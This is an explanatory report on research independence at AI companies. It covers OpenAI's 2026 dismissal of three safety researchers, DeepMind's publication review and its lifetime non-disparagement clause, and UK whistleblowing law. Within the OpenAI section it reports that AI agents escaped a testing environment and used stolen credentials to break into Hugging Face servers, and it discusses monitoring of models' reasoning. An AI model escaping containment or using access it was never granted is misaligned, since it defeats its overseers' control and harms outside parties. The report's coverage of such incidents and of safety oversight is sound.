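# Protecting research independence inside AI companies: voluntary safeguards and legal mandates

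## What research independence means and the case against relying on a company's permission

Research independence is a researcher's freedom to choose questions, get the data needed to answer them, and report the findings unaltered and without reprisal. Universities promise their staff most of this as academic freedom, but company researchers have only as much as their employer grants. This has become a public issue in artificial intelligence (AI) because a handful of companies build the most capable systems and also employ many of the people best placed to find problems with them.

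Some people would protect research independence through voluntary safeguards, which a company adopts by policy, custom, contract or public promise without a law requiring them. Others want mandates, which are duties or rights that the law sets and a court or public authority enforces. They think voluntary safeguards give only independence by permission, a freedom that lasts as long as the employer allows it.

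### Why research inside AI companies matters to the public

Industry increasingly dominates the computing power, large datasets and highly skilled people that modern AI research needs, according to a *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, summarised in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. Companies account for over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and developers disclose least about the most capable ones. The research group Epoch AI identified no notable 2024 model from a university, as *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) notes. Academics can rent chips from cloud providers, but renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can cost more than they can afford, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). *Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal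 Government* (2025) reports that the share of AI PhDs who chose industry over academia rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022.

Data may be the hardest of these gaps to close. Strauss, Moure and colleagues pointed out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) that only the companies hold the logs of how models respond to users, the reports of safety incidents, the datasets that shape a model's behaviour and the results of internal tests. Outsiders can question a chatbot themselves, but they cannot learn from that how often it has misled the people who rely on it. Strauss and colleagues sampled work from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The universities produced 795 papers on safety and reliability and the companies 383, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each collected far more citations for such work than any one of the universities.

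Company researchers' findings usually go through publication review before release, in which the company may approve, delay, edit or block a paper. Scientists in the technology industry generally sign extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues observed in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). Review has ordinary uses, such as catching users' private data, an unfixed security flaw, or a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

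The same procedure lets a company soften a finding it dislikes. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had told its AI researchers to strike a positive tone on "sensitive" topics. A co-author of one paper on language models called the edits by Google's legal department "deeply insidious." VentureBeat recounts both episodes. University researchers can also be subject to company review. Strauss and colleagues note that academic partnerships with AI companies typically require corporate approval before publication.

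### The four parts of research independence

A company can honour part of the definition and empty the rest, so the parts need separate treatment.

Research independence starts with the freedom to choose the question, because a company doesn't need to suppress a study that never began. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses, and that research on ethics and bias now came only from universities. They blame commercial incentives, which are probably part of the reason, but only 6% of the universities' papers dealt with the same high-stakes topics. Missing data may explain both figures.

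Researchers then need access to models, logs and computing power to answer the question. A professor may be entirely free to study a leading AI system but have no means of doing so. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes this as formal academic freedom alongside "a material inability to investigate". Researchers at poorer universities often make do with free versions or older models, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

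Freedom to publish covers what a paper contains as well as whether it appears. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. When the company's researchers measured benefits to well-being, they counted a result as significant at p < 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 10% of the time. Collaborations that looked for harmful effects on the 2020 US election used a stricter test, which corrects for the number of comparisons. Under that test, a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform was not significant (p = 0.015 before correction, 0.076 after). It would have passed the test for benefits. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, but doing so only for harms made them harder to establish than benefits, without anyone having to block a paper.

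Freedom from reprisal means more than keeping one's job. Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research project and helped organise a staff walkout, said the company told her she would have to "abandon" her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay, according to the AI Now Institute, which she co-founded. In 2020, members of Google's Ethical AI team complained that managers sometimes used reorganisations to move outspoken staff into new roles.

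### The permission argument, step by step

The case against relying on a company's permission runs as follows.

1. The company controls the researcher's job, the data and, through publication review, the paper.
2. The company's interests sometimes oppose a finding.
3. Whoever grants a protection can withdraw it, and has most reason to do so when a finding hurts.
4. Researchers foresee this and censor themselves, so the protection can fail before anybody withdraws it.

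Its proponents conclude that only a protection outside the company's control can secure research independence.

Hardly anyone disputes that the company controls the researcher's job, the data and the paper. The conflict of interest is more open to argument, because companies often gain by finding faults early. Bak-Coleman and colleagues concede that many problems have an easy remedy, or one the company can survive, such as a recall. The conflict becomes severe when no remedy would preserve the profit. Asbestos companies were among the first to see what their product did to lungs, and Exxon had accurate forecasts of global warming by the late 1970s. Neither industry disclosed what it knew. These are not AI companies, but their history supports the claim that companies sometimes withhold damaging findings, and the argument depends on nothing stronger.

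Evidence of self-censorship consists mostly of testimony. According to Brown's *Ex-Google researcher*, Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, told a conference in 2021 that "the moment you push a little hard, you're out", and that those who survive may be the ones who avoid whatever the company finds important. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, describe a similar effect in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, writing that their former colleagues were "left guessing where the line is". This evidence is limited because all four had fallen out with their employers, and studies that researchers were afraid to start leave no record to count. Defenders of voluntary safeguards can also argue that clear written rules would end the guessing without a law, and Korbak and colleagues themselves asked OpenAI for such rules.

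Most of the dispute is about a company's ability to withdraw its permission, and whether this justifies a legal mandate. A weak company promise does not show that a law would protect research independence better, since legislatures repeal laws and regulators fail to enforce them.

### Early statements of the argument

Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in the *UCLA Law Review* in 2019 that because trade secrecy and copyright can impede disclosure about AI systems, whistleblowing "might be an appropriate avenue", as quoted by the Whistleblowers Blog. Whistleblower protection is a legal ban on punishing people who report specified wrongdoing or danger to specified recipients. In late November 2020, Gebru asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on something similar for AI ethics researchers. Her employment at Google ended two days later, according to The Dissenter's *Google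 Employees Demand Whistleblower Protections After Retaliation Against AI Researchers*. She had refused to retract a paper on the risks of large language models, or to remove the Google employees' names from it, without a fuller explanation. Google said she resigned, but Gebru said Google fired her.

Her colleagues on the Ethical AI team first asked Google to commit itself publicly to academic integrity. Their research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests", they wrote that December in a letter that Fortune (2020) reported. By March 2021 Google had also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, and the staff group Google Walkout For Real Change turned to Congress and the state legislatures for legal protection, calling existing whistleblower law "wholly insufficient" for technology companies. The group also urged conferences to refuse papers that corporate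 lawyers had edited, and potential recruits to stay away from Google. Legal protection also had support well outside the protest. A week earlier, VentureBeat noted, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had recommended that the government protect workers who raise concerns about irresponsible AI development.

Later that year, Whittaker (2021) extended the argument to universities in *The Steep Cost of Capture*. She argued that concentrated data and computing power let technology firms shape "what we do—and do not—know about AI", and compared their influence with that of the US military over Cold War science, when dissenters suffered for their views. According to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, the ties she had in mind include industry-sponsored doctoral programmes and company offices on campus.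 If she is right, a law that protects only employees leaves much of the problem unsolved.

A White House agreement revived the dispute in September 2026. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan that relies on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) objected in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that under such a plan a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". A day later, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the plan a positive step in many ways but said it left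 questions open.

### Why withdrawal can be costly

Even if an employer can withdraw a protection, doing so may harm it more than publishing an awkward paper would have. This is the best answer to the argument against relying on a company's permission, and it has some merit.

Google did face consequences over the departures of Gebru and Mitchell. Almost 2,700 employees and more than 4,300 other people signed a letter supporting Gebru, and a leading conference on fairness in computing suspended Google's sponsorship. Google reorganised its ethics teams and promised to reform its research review, but neither researcher got her job back. These consequences also depended on publicity, which a study does not attract when a manager quietly drops it.

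Staff whom rivals would gladly hire have more leverage. Google let a military drone contract lapse after employees protested, and Gebru, despite her criticism, said that workers with a coalition around them "can do a lot" even without legal protection. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back four days later, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026). Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The staff had real power, but they used it to defeat the body that oversaw the company. A single researcher with an unwelcome finding cannot count on the same support from colleagues.

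A company cannot rewrite a contract on its own, and a contract could give researchers a publication right, an enforceable entitlement to publish findings, usually after a limited period for review. Researchers would first have to obtain this clause, and would still have to sue a much richer opponent to enforce it. At present, the contracts that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe mostly require researchers to stay silent.

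Companies can also hand power to an independent board. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, recommend irrevocable funding and members whom the company can remove only for cause. They are not neutral, because they sit on Meta's Oversight Board, which launched in 2019 and rules on what users may post. Still, the board has issued more than 200 decisions, and its orders to restore or remove posts have been binding on Meta. Its money sits in an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take it back, and there is enough to run through 2028, according to Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*. But Meta is the trust's only contributor, as Just Security points out, and it can decline to pay again. Google's external AI ethics council did not last as long, because Google disbanded it.

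AI companies have created their own oversight structures. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, though Yoshino and Lemos complain that its governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve one-year terms and shareholders can override it. OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general under which a safety committee of its non-profit parent can halt the release of a model. That commitment is harder to drop than a promise to its own staff would be. However, these powers concern directors and products, and do not directly help a researcher whose paper the company has blocked.

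### Ranking protections by how hard they are to withdraw

| Form of protection | Who can withdraw it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | Any manager with enough authority, without notice | Colleagues' disapproval |
| Written policy or public promise | The company's leadership | Embarrassment, since outsiders can compare the words with the conduct |
| Contract | Neither side alone while it runs | A lawsuit for breach |
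| Governance structure | Founders, shareholders or directors, under the charter or trust | Voting thresholds, fixed terms, money already committed |
| Statute | The legislature; courts can strike it down | Public debate and a vote, or a successful legal challenge |

This ranking of protections by how hard they are to withdraw is approximate. A long contract may outlast a board whose members serve for a year. The ranking also doesn't measure how much each protection covers. A statute may protect a report to a regulator but not a published paper, while a generous company policy covers both until someone changes it. Custom is clearly the weakest protection. Korbak and colleagues say they worked within OpenAI's norms at the time, but they had no document that could settle whether they did.

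### Objections to mandates, and the questions for each case

Mandates have costs that voluntary safeguards avoid.

- Compelled disclosure can destroy the value of a trade secret, the concern behind xAI's lawsuit against California.
- A right to speak to outsiders can let sensitive information escape, and OpenAI defended its dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
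- Rules that bind companies in one country may help their competitors elsewhere.
- A company that must disclose whatever it finds has a reason not to look, and Meta staff have alleged that its lawyers advised against gathering sensitive data for fear of regulators.
- Disclosure may expose a company to lawsuits, which is why Strauss and colleagues think outside access probably needs a safe harbour, a promise or law that shields people who meet stated conditions from lawsuits or penalties.
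- Legislation is slow, and Yoshino and Lemos warn that by the time it arrives the companies have moved on to the next generation of technology.

Each protection has to be assessed separately at each company, using four questions. Who can withdraw the protection, and does that person need anyone else's consent? Who would notice if a finding never left the company? Who enforces the protection, and have they ever done so? What are its downsides for the company, the researcher and the public, including the loss of any research the company decides not to do because of it?

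## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they followed the working norms of the time, and two of them say OpenAI faulted them for how they dealt with outside safety groups. The three depended mostly on custom, the weakest protection a researcher can have. OpenAI defends the dismissals on security grounds, which are probably the best reason for letting a company control what its researchers tell outsiders.

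### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

OpenAI had dismissed researchers for alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the reasoning researcher Pavel Izmailov, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. It was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that OpenAI had reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about its poor cybersecurity. He said the supposed leak was a planning document that he had cleared of sensitive details and sent to three outside researchers for comment, which he described as normal practice at OpenAI. This is only his account, but Korbak and Balesni would say much the same two years later.

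In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company for life. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Within days Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised. OpenAI released most former employees from the clause and promised not to take back their shares.

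Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind went further in June 2024, in an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that a person has earned.
2. It will give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
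3. It will let them raise concerns openly with the same bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company, because the employee judges whether the other routes have failed. In return, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it first. OpenAI pointed to its existing anonymous hotline and did not adopt the principles.

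That July, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. According to the Whistleblowers Blog, five senators led by Brian Schatz then asked Altman about employee agreements that may have stopped staff from reporting risks to regulators. OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying it had already removed the non-disparagement terms, and later published its policy on raising concerns.

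Complaints about limits on publishing led to less change. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what it considered fit to publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for such systems, left that October. He wrote that the limits on publishing had become too much for him, although he thought some were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's rules. OpenAI disbanded his team and reassigned its members. Fortune reported that around half of the company's safety staff had already left by August, though for various reasons.

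OpenAI's economists made the same complaint a year later. WIRED reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham had left the company's economic research team after warning colleagues that the team was becoming an advocacy arm of OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, defended the company's approach in a memo to staff but offered researchers no new right to publish. He wrote that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects.

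OpenAI backed down quickly over its exit agreements, which former staff could show to a journalist and which immediately embarrassed the company. A decision not to publish a paper seldom leaves such a damaging document, which may be why pressure achieved less on publication decisions.

### From the Hugging Face breach to the dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI gave six days of access to its internal records to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR released a detailed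 report in late August, and on 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators continuing access to the company.

Korbak and Balesni also worked on monitorability, which is how well people can follow a model's written reasoning and notice when it plans something harmful. Korbak had helped investigate why monitorability had dropped in OpenAI's Astra models. Balesni was trying to get rival companies to commit to preserving it. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. A petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees popularized the term.

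On 1 September, *The Information* published an article about the technique behind Astra and the concerns it had raised. A month later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals.

### What each side says

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three researchers of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct. It did not say what the information was, but Bloomberg reported that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure (cited in Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026).

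The researchers responded on 8 October by publishing a letter to three OpenAI bodies responsible for safety. Korbak and colleagues said they did not believe they had ever dealt with external parties "outside the mandates of our jobs". They denied being The Information's source and said its article had damaged their work on monitorability. They had also heard rumours about a leaked board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

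Each of the three also gave a separate account. Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the one reason he was given was the way he had communicated with METR, and that he got nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In the letter, the three describe the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and say OpenAI was making up its internal policies as it went along.

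Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he discussed his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him calling the dismissals "pretextual" and inviting OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing.

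Wang's case concerns her access to an executive's email inbox, which OpenAI had given her for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but that it did not. Messages from her inbox and the executive's then appeared together, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. In a memo to staff on 7 October, which the company later gave to NPR, a research leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. The researchers had recommended giving outside evaluators the promised access, keeping the most advanced models monitorable, and supporting open discussion with outside safety groups, including clear rules on how staff may work with them. On 9 October, OpenAI said publicly that the dismissals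 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, the Associated Press reported.

These statements are not entirely consistent. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it answered Forlini, but it told NPR, in the broadcaster's paraphrase, that the mishandling of information "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group. That seems to imply that contact with the group was part of the complaint, as Korbak says. It also means the researchers' public accounts may omit other complaints OpenAI has against them.

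### What has happened since 9 October

Later reports added a possible reason for OpenAI's suspicion. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), the company had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes them as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outsiders.

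On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman eleven sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

Their letter also complained about an earlier reply from OpenAI. Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin reports that OpenAI left those warnings out when it replied to Casar in August. If this is accurate, staff could raise concerns inside the company but could not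 make anyone act on them, and OpenAI did not tell Congress about the warnings.

The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November, but a letter from members of Congress does not oblige a company to answer. No reply appears to be public, and the dismissals do not appear to have led to a lawsuit, an independent finding or new written rules on outside contact. California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission are investigating OpenAI over security incidents and safety practices, not the dismissals. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

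OpenAI has not said publicly which information left the company, who received it, or which written rule each researcher broke. It is also unclear whether OpenAI recovered the content of the Signal messages or only saw that the setting was on, which would be much weaker evidence.

### The security objection

A company has good reasons to control what its researchers publish or tell outsiders, because some information could do serious harm and nobody can take it back once it is out. But the risks differ, and so do the precautions a company could set in advance.

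| What could get out | Possible harm | A rule the company could write in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work | Anyone with a copy can run the model and strip out its safeguards | Weights stay on company systems, and outside evaluators test the model there |
| Training methods and model designs | Rivals save themselves costly research | Papers report results without the recipe; evaluators who need the details sign confidentiality agreements |
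| Unpatched security flaws | Attackers use the flaw before anyone repairs it | Researchers publish after the repair or after a fixed deadline |
| Dangerous knowledge, such as steps for making a weapon | Anyone can follow the instructions | Researchers report that the model can supply the steps but leave them out |

Model weights are the easiest to deal with, because hardly any safety finding requires a company to release them. Flaws and dangerous instructions require delaying publication or deleting details, but this usually leaves the finding intact.

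Model designs are a harder case because a safety concern may be about the design itself. Suppose a company adopts a method that makes its models' reasoning harder to read. A researcher can hardly warn other companies against the method without describing it, and rivals may want that description. Balesni's work on monitorability commitments was closely related to this problem. A researcher acting in good faith and a worried security officer could disagree about whether the same redacted document was safe to share.

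The company's case for discretion goes beyond this list. Nobody can foresee every sensitive fact, particularly during an incident like the Hugging Face breach. Individually harmless remarks, such as one about hardware and another about a model's speed, can together reveal a training method. Some insiders are also hostile. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal. The accusation does not involve the three researchers, but it helps explain why OpenAI might have been suspicious of secret chats.

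Some people outside OpenAI share the concern. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI, said that no law he knew of protected disclosures to private safety organisations, and that the law "probably shouldn't". Nolan reports that Bullock reserved judgement on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three.

The main reply is that security requires rules, redaction and secure channels, which can all work without open-ended discretion. The rules would specify what information must never leave the company, which organisations staff may talk to, who decides doubtful cases and how long they have to decide. A second person would check redacted documents. Staff would talk to evaluators on a system that admits only named people and records the conversations.

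Software security already works partly this way. A researcher who finds a flaw commonly tells the maker privately, to give it time to fix the flaw, and publishes after a set period, often 90 days, even if the maker has not fixed it.

A recorded channel might have prevented much of the argument over the Signal chats. Disappearing messages are an ordinary privacy setting, and using them does not prove wrongdoing. But they can leave a company unable to see what information left the company, and researchers unable to show that they removed the sensitive parts. However, managers may be able to read a recorded channel, so staff who want to report those managers will avoid it. They would need a separate confidential route, such as the one in the second Right to Warn principle.

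Written rules would still require some judgement. The three researchers themselves say that policy was changing during the Hugging Face investigation, so a rulebook from the previous year might not have helped Korbak much. It could still have specified whom to ask and entitled him to a written answer within a day or two. The person deciding should preferably have no stake in whether the finding embarrasses the company, because a company that wrongly blocks a warning may avoid trouble while the public bears the risk.

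Security concerns also do little to explain why OpenAI gave Korbak no written reasons. He already knew what he had told METR, so a confidential letter to him would have revealed nothing new. OpenAI may have had other motives for saying little, such as avoiding a lawsuit, but these are unrelated to security.

### How far the case supports the permission argument

If OpenAI's account is correct, it dismissed the three for breaking clear policies more than once, and the case gives little support to the claim that companies withdraw researchers' freedom when it becomes inconvenient. A law protecting research independence might well have allowed the same dismissals, since even the Right to Warn signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets when they raise concerns.

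If the researchers are correct, OpenAI treated conduct that it had accepted in September as grounds for dismissal in October. Critics of voluntary safeguards predict this kind of reversal. It would be especially worrying here because Korbak's and Balesni's outside contacts were part of safety work that OpenAI had publicly endorsed.

Both sides could also be partly right. Companies often have strict written rules but looser habits, particularly when people are working fast. OpenAI's policy could have been clear even though the researchers were doing what everyone did. Staff in that position have little security, because a manager can enforce the neglected rule against anyone at any time. No public evidence shows that this happened at OpenAI, and it would not explain Wang's case, which depends on whether she opened one email by accident.

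Unwritten norms are weak whichever account is true. OpenAI investigated the researchers, judged them, kept the evidence and decided how much to reveal. The three bodies the researchers appealed to all belong to OpenAI. With only unwritten norms to point to, they had no outsider with the power to look at the messages and decide the dispute.

The effect on other staff is harder to judge. Wang warned that others could lose their jobs "without being told why", NPR reported, while OpenAI insists that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. But a researcher who is unsure what is allowed and wants to avoid dismissal can talk to outside evaluators less.

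The dismissals brought OpenAI bad publicity and questions from Congress. OpenAI also publicly agreed with recommendations that include clear rules for working with outside safety groups. Outsiders can try to hold it to that promise, but OpenAI alone decides when to write the rules and what they allow.

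## Google DeepMind's publication rules and lifetime ban on criticism

Google DeepMind, the London-based AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, has its main restrictions in writing, whereas the researchers OpenAI dismissed had mostly unwritten norms to rely on. DeepMind has tightened its publication review, and some of its UK staff have contracts with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. In November 2026 Google said it would not enforce the clause against people who criticise the company after leaving.

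### Publication review since 2025

DeepMind built its reputation on published research, such as its work on AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that the company had made publishing harder. Papers on generative AI that it considers "strategic" now wait six months before release. Authors often have to convince several members of staff that a paper is worth publishing.

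Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Google's Gemini models look bad beside others. Withholding unflattering comparisons is much harder to defend than withholding innovations to protect an investment, because it keeps customers from learning which model is better or safer.

One current employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rivals, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. The same employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, for fear of seeming to retaliate against OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said it publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. The evidence that DeepMind suppressed the Gemini paper is thin because it comes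 from a single anonymous employee, although the former researchers described the same reluctance.

Some staff disliked the change. One doubted the company would publish the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most modern chatbots, today. Another said being unable to publish ruins a researcher's career. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that the new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. The person close to the company said the rules spared researchers from working on papers the company would refuse anyway, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

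DeepMind's reported rules combine a six-month delay with a veto, and the company decides what counts as strategic. The delay alone would not be severe, since a conference can take almost as long to review a paper. If DeepMind guaranteed release after six months, its researchers would have something close to a publication right, but the veto lets the company refuse a paper altogether. Google's disputes over AI ethics papers in 2020 and 2021 were also about who could refuse a paper and for what reasons.

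Google can also affect research without changing its publication rules. Its decision to move a 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs raised fears that the team would lose access and independence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

### The lifetime clause and the staff protest

The dispute over employment contracts began with the resignation of Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who worked on routing electricity more efficiently. She left in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, as Biddle reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). She then criticised Google publicly, although her contract forbade it for life. She said she had always been prepared to lose her job, but "being sued by Google is different", according to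 Breese's *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026).

Liguori objected to how Google sells its technology, and no one had blocked a paper of hers. Her case matters to research independence because the same clause would apply to a former researcher who published an unwelcome finding.

A second DeepMind researcher resigned that month over military work, and UK colleagues began checking their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). On 3 November the Washington Post reported on the protest that followed. The newspaper had seen a contract in which the ban continued after employment with no end date, according to *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web. One employee said dozens of people had joined a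 discussion of the contracts on an internal platform, where some posted emojis alluding to George Orwell's *1984*.

Two current employees spoke to the Post anonymously because they feared reprisals. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one as saying that the public "wants to know and deserves to know" about the risks of AI. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports Google's reply that it had always encouraged "an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising problems. Liguori had a poor experience with those channels. She told Breese that a senior manager had refused to let her discuss an Israeli government contract at a team meeting, and that Google deleted links she posted if they contained the word "genocide".

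### What Google has changed

Accounts of Google's concessions differ in their wording, and the differences matter to anyone deciding whether to speak.

| Group | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New hires | Google has dropped the part of the clause that applies after employment ends |
| People who have left | The clause stays in their contracts, but Google says it will not enforce it |
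| Current staff with older contracts | The ban applies while they work there; Google says it will not enforce it once they leave |

Breese reports that the executive's statement went to Google's UK staff and concerned workers who criticise the company after leaving. Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google's complicity* (2026) also describes it as covering people who had left. Neither account describes it as covering current employees. It is also unclear whether the statement protects someone who criticised Google while employed there and then resigned.

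New researchers may still be unable to criticise Google publicly without resigning first. The A.V. Club wrote that Google had begun removing the agreement from new contracts, but Spider's Web and IBTimes UK report only that the restrictions no longer apply after employees leave.

Older contracts had not changed by 5 November. On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company was "looking to retroactively amend" them, which describes a plan rather than a completed change. She sympathises with the staff and includes no confirmation from Google.

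### What UK whistleblowing law already makes unenforceable

Part of the clause is void whatever Google promises, because the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids a contract term in so far as it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. A protected disclosure must contain information, not merely an opinion. The worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed wrongs, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to someone's health or safety, or the concealment of any of these.

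The law makes it easiest for workers to report to their employer, and sets somewhat stricter terms for reports to designated regulators. A worker who goes to a newspaper must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and act reasonably in the circumstances. Usually the worker must first have raised the matter with the employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear reprisal or the destruction of evidence. The law relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious wrongdoing.

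| What a former researcher does | Probable effect on the clause |
|---|---|
| Gives the responsible regulator evidence that a product endangers users | Void |
| Gives a newspaper the same evidence after the company ignored it | Void, if the further conditions are met |
| Publishes a study showing that a model is less accurate than its rivals | Stands, unless the study reveals danger or a breach of law |
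| Says the company is wrong to sell AI to armies | Stands, because this is an opinion |

Many warnings about advanced AI concern harms that may never happen. The Act covers dangers that are "likely", and in *Kraus v Penna*, a case about breaches of legal duty, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read that word as more probable than not. A researcher who thinks a model has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster could argue that a chance that high already puts people in danger. That argument seems reasonable, but few people would want to test it in court.

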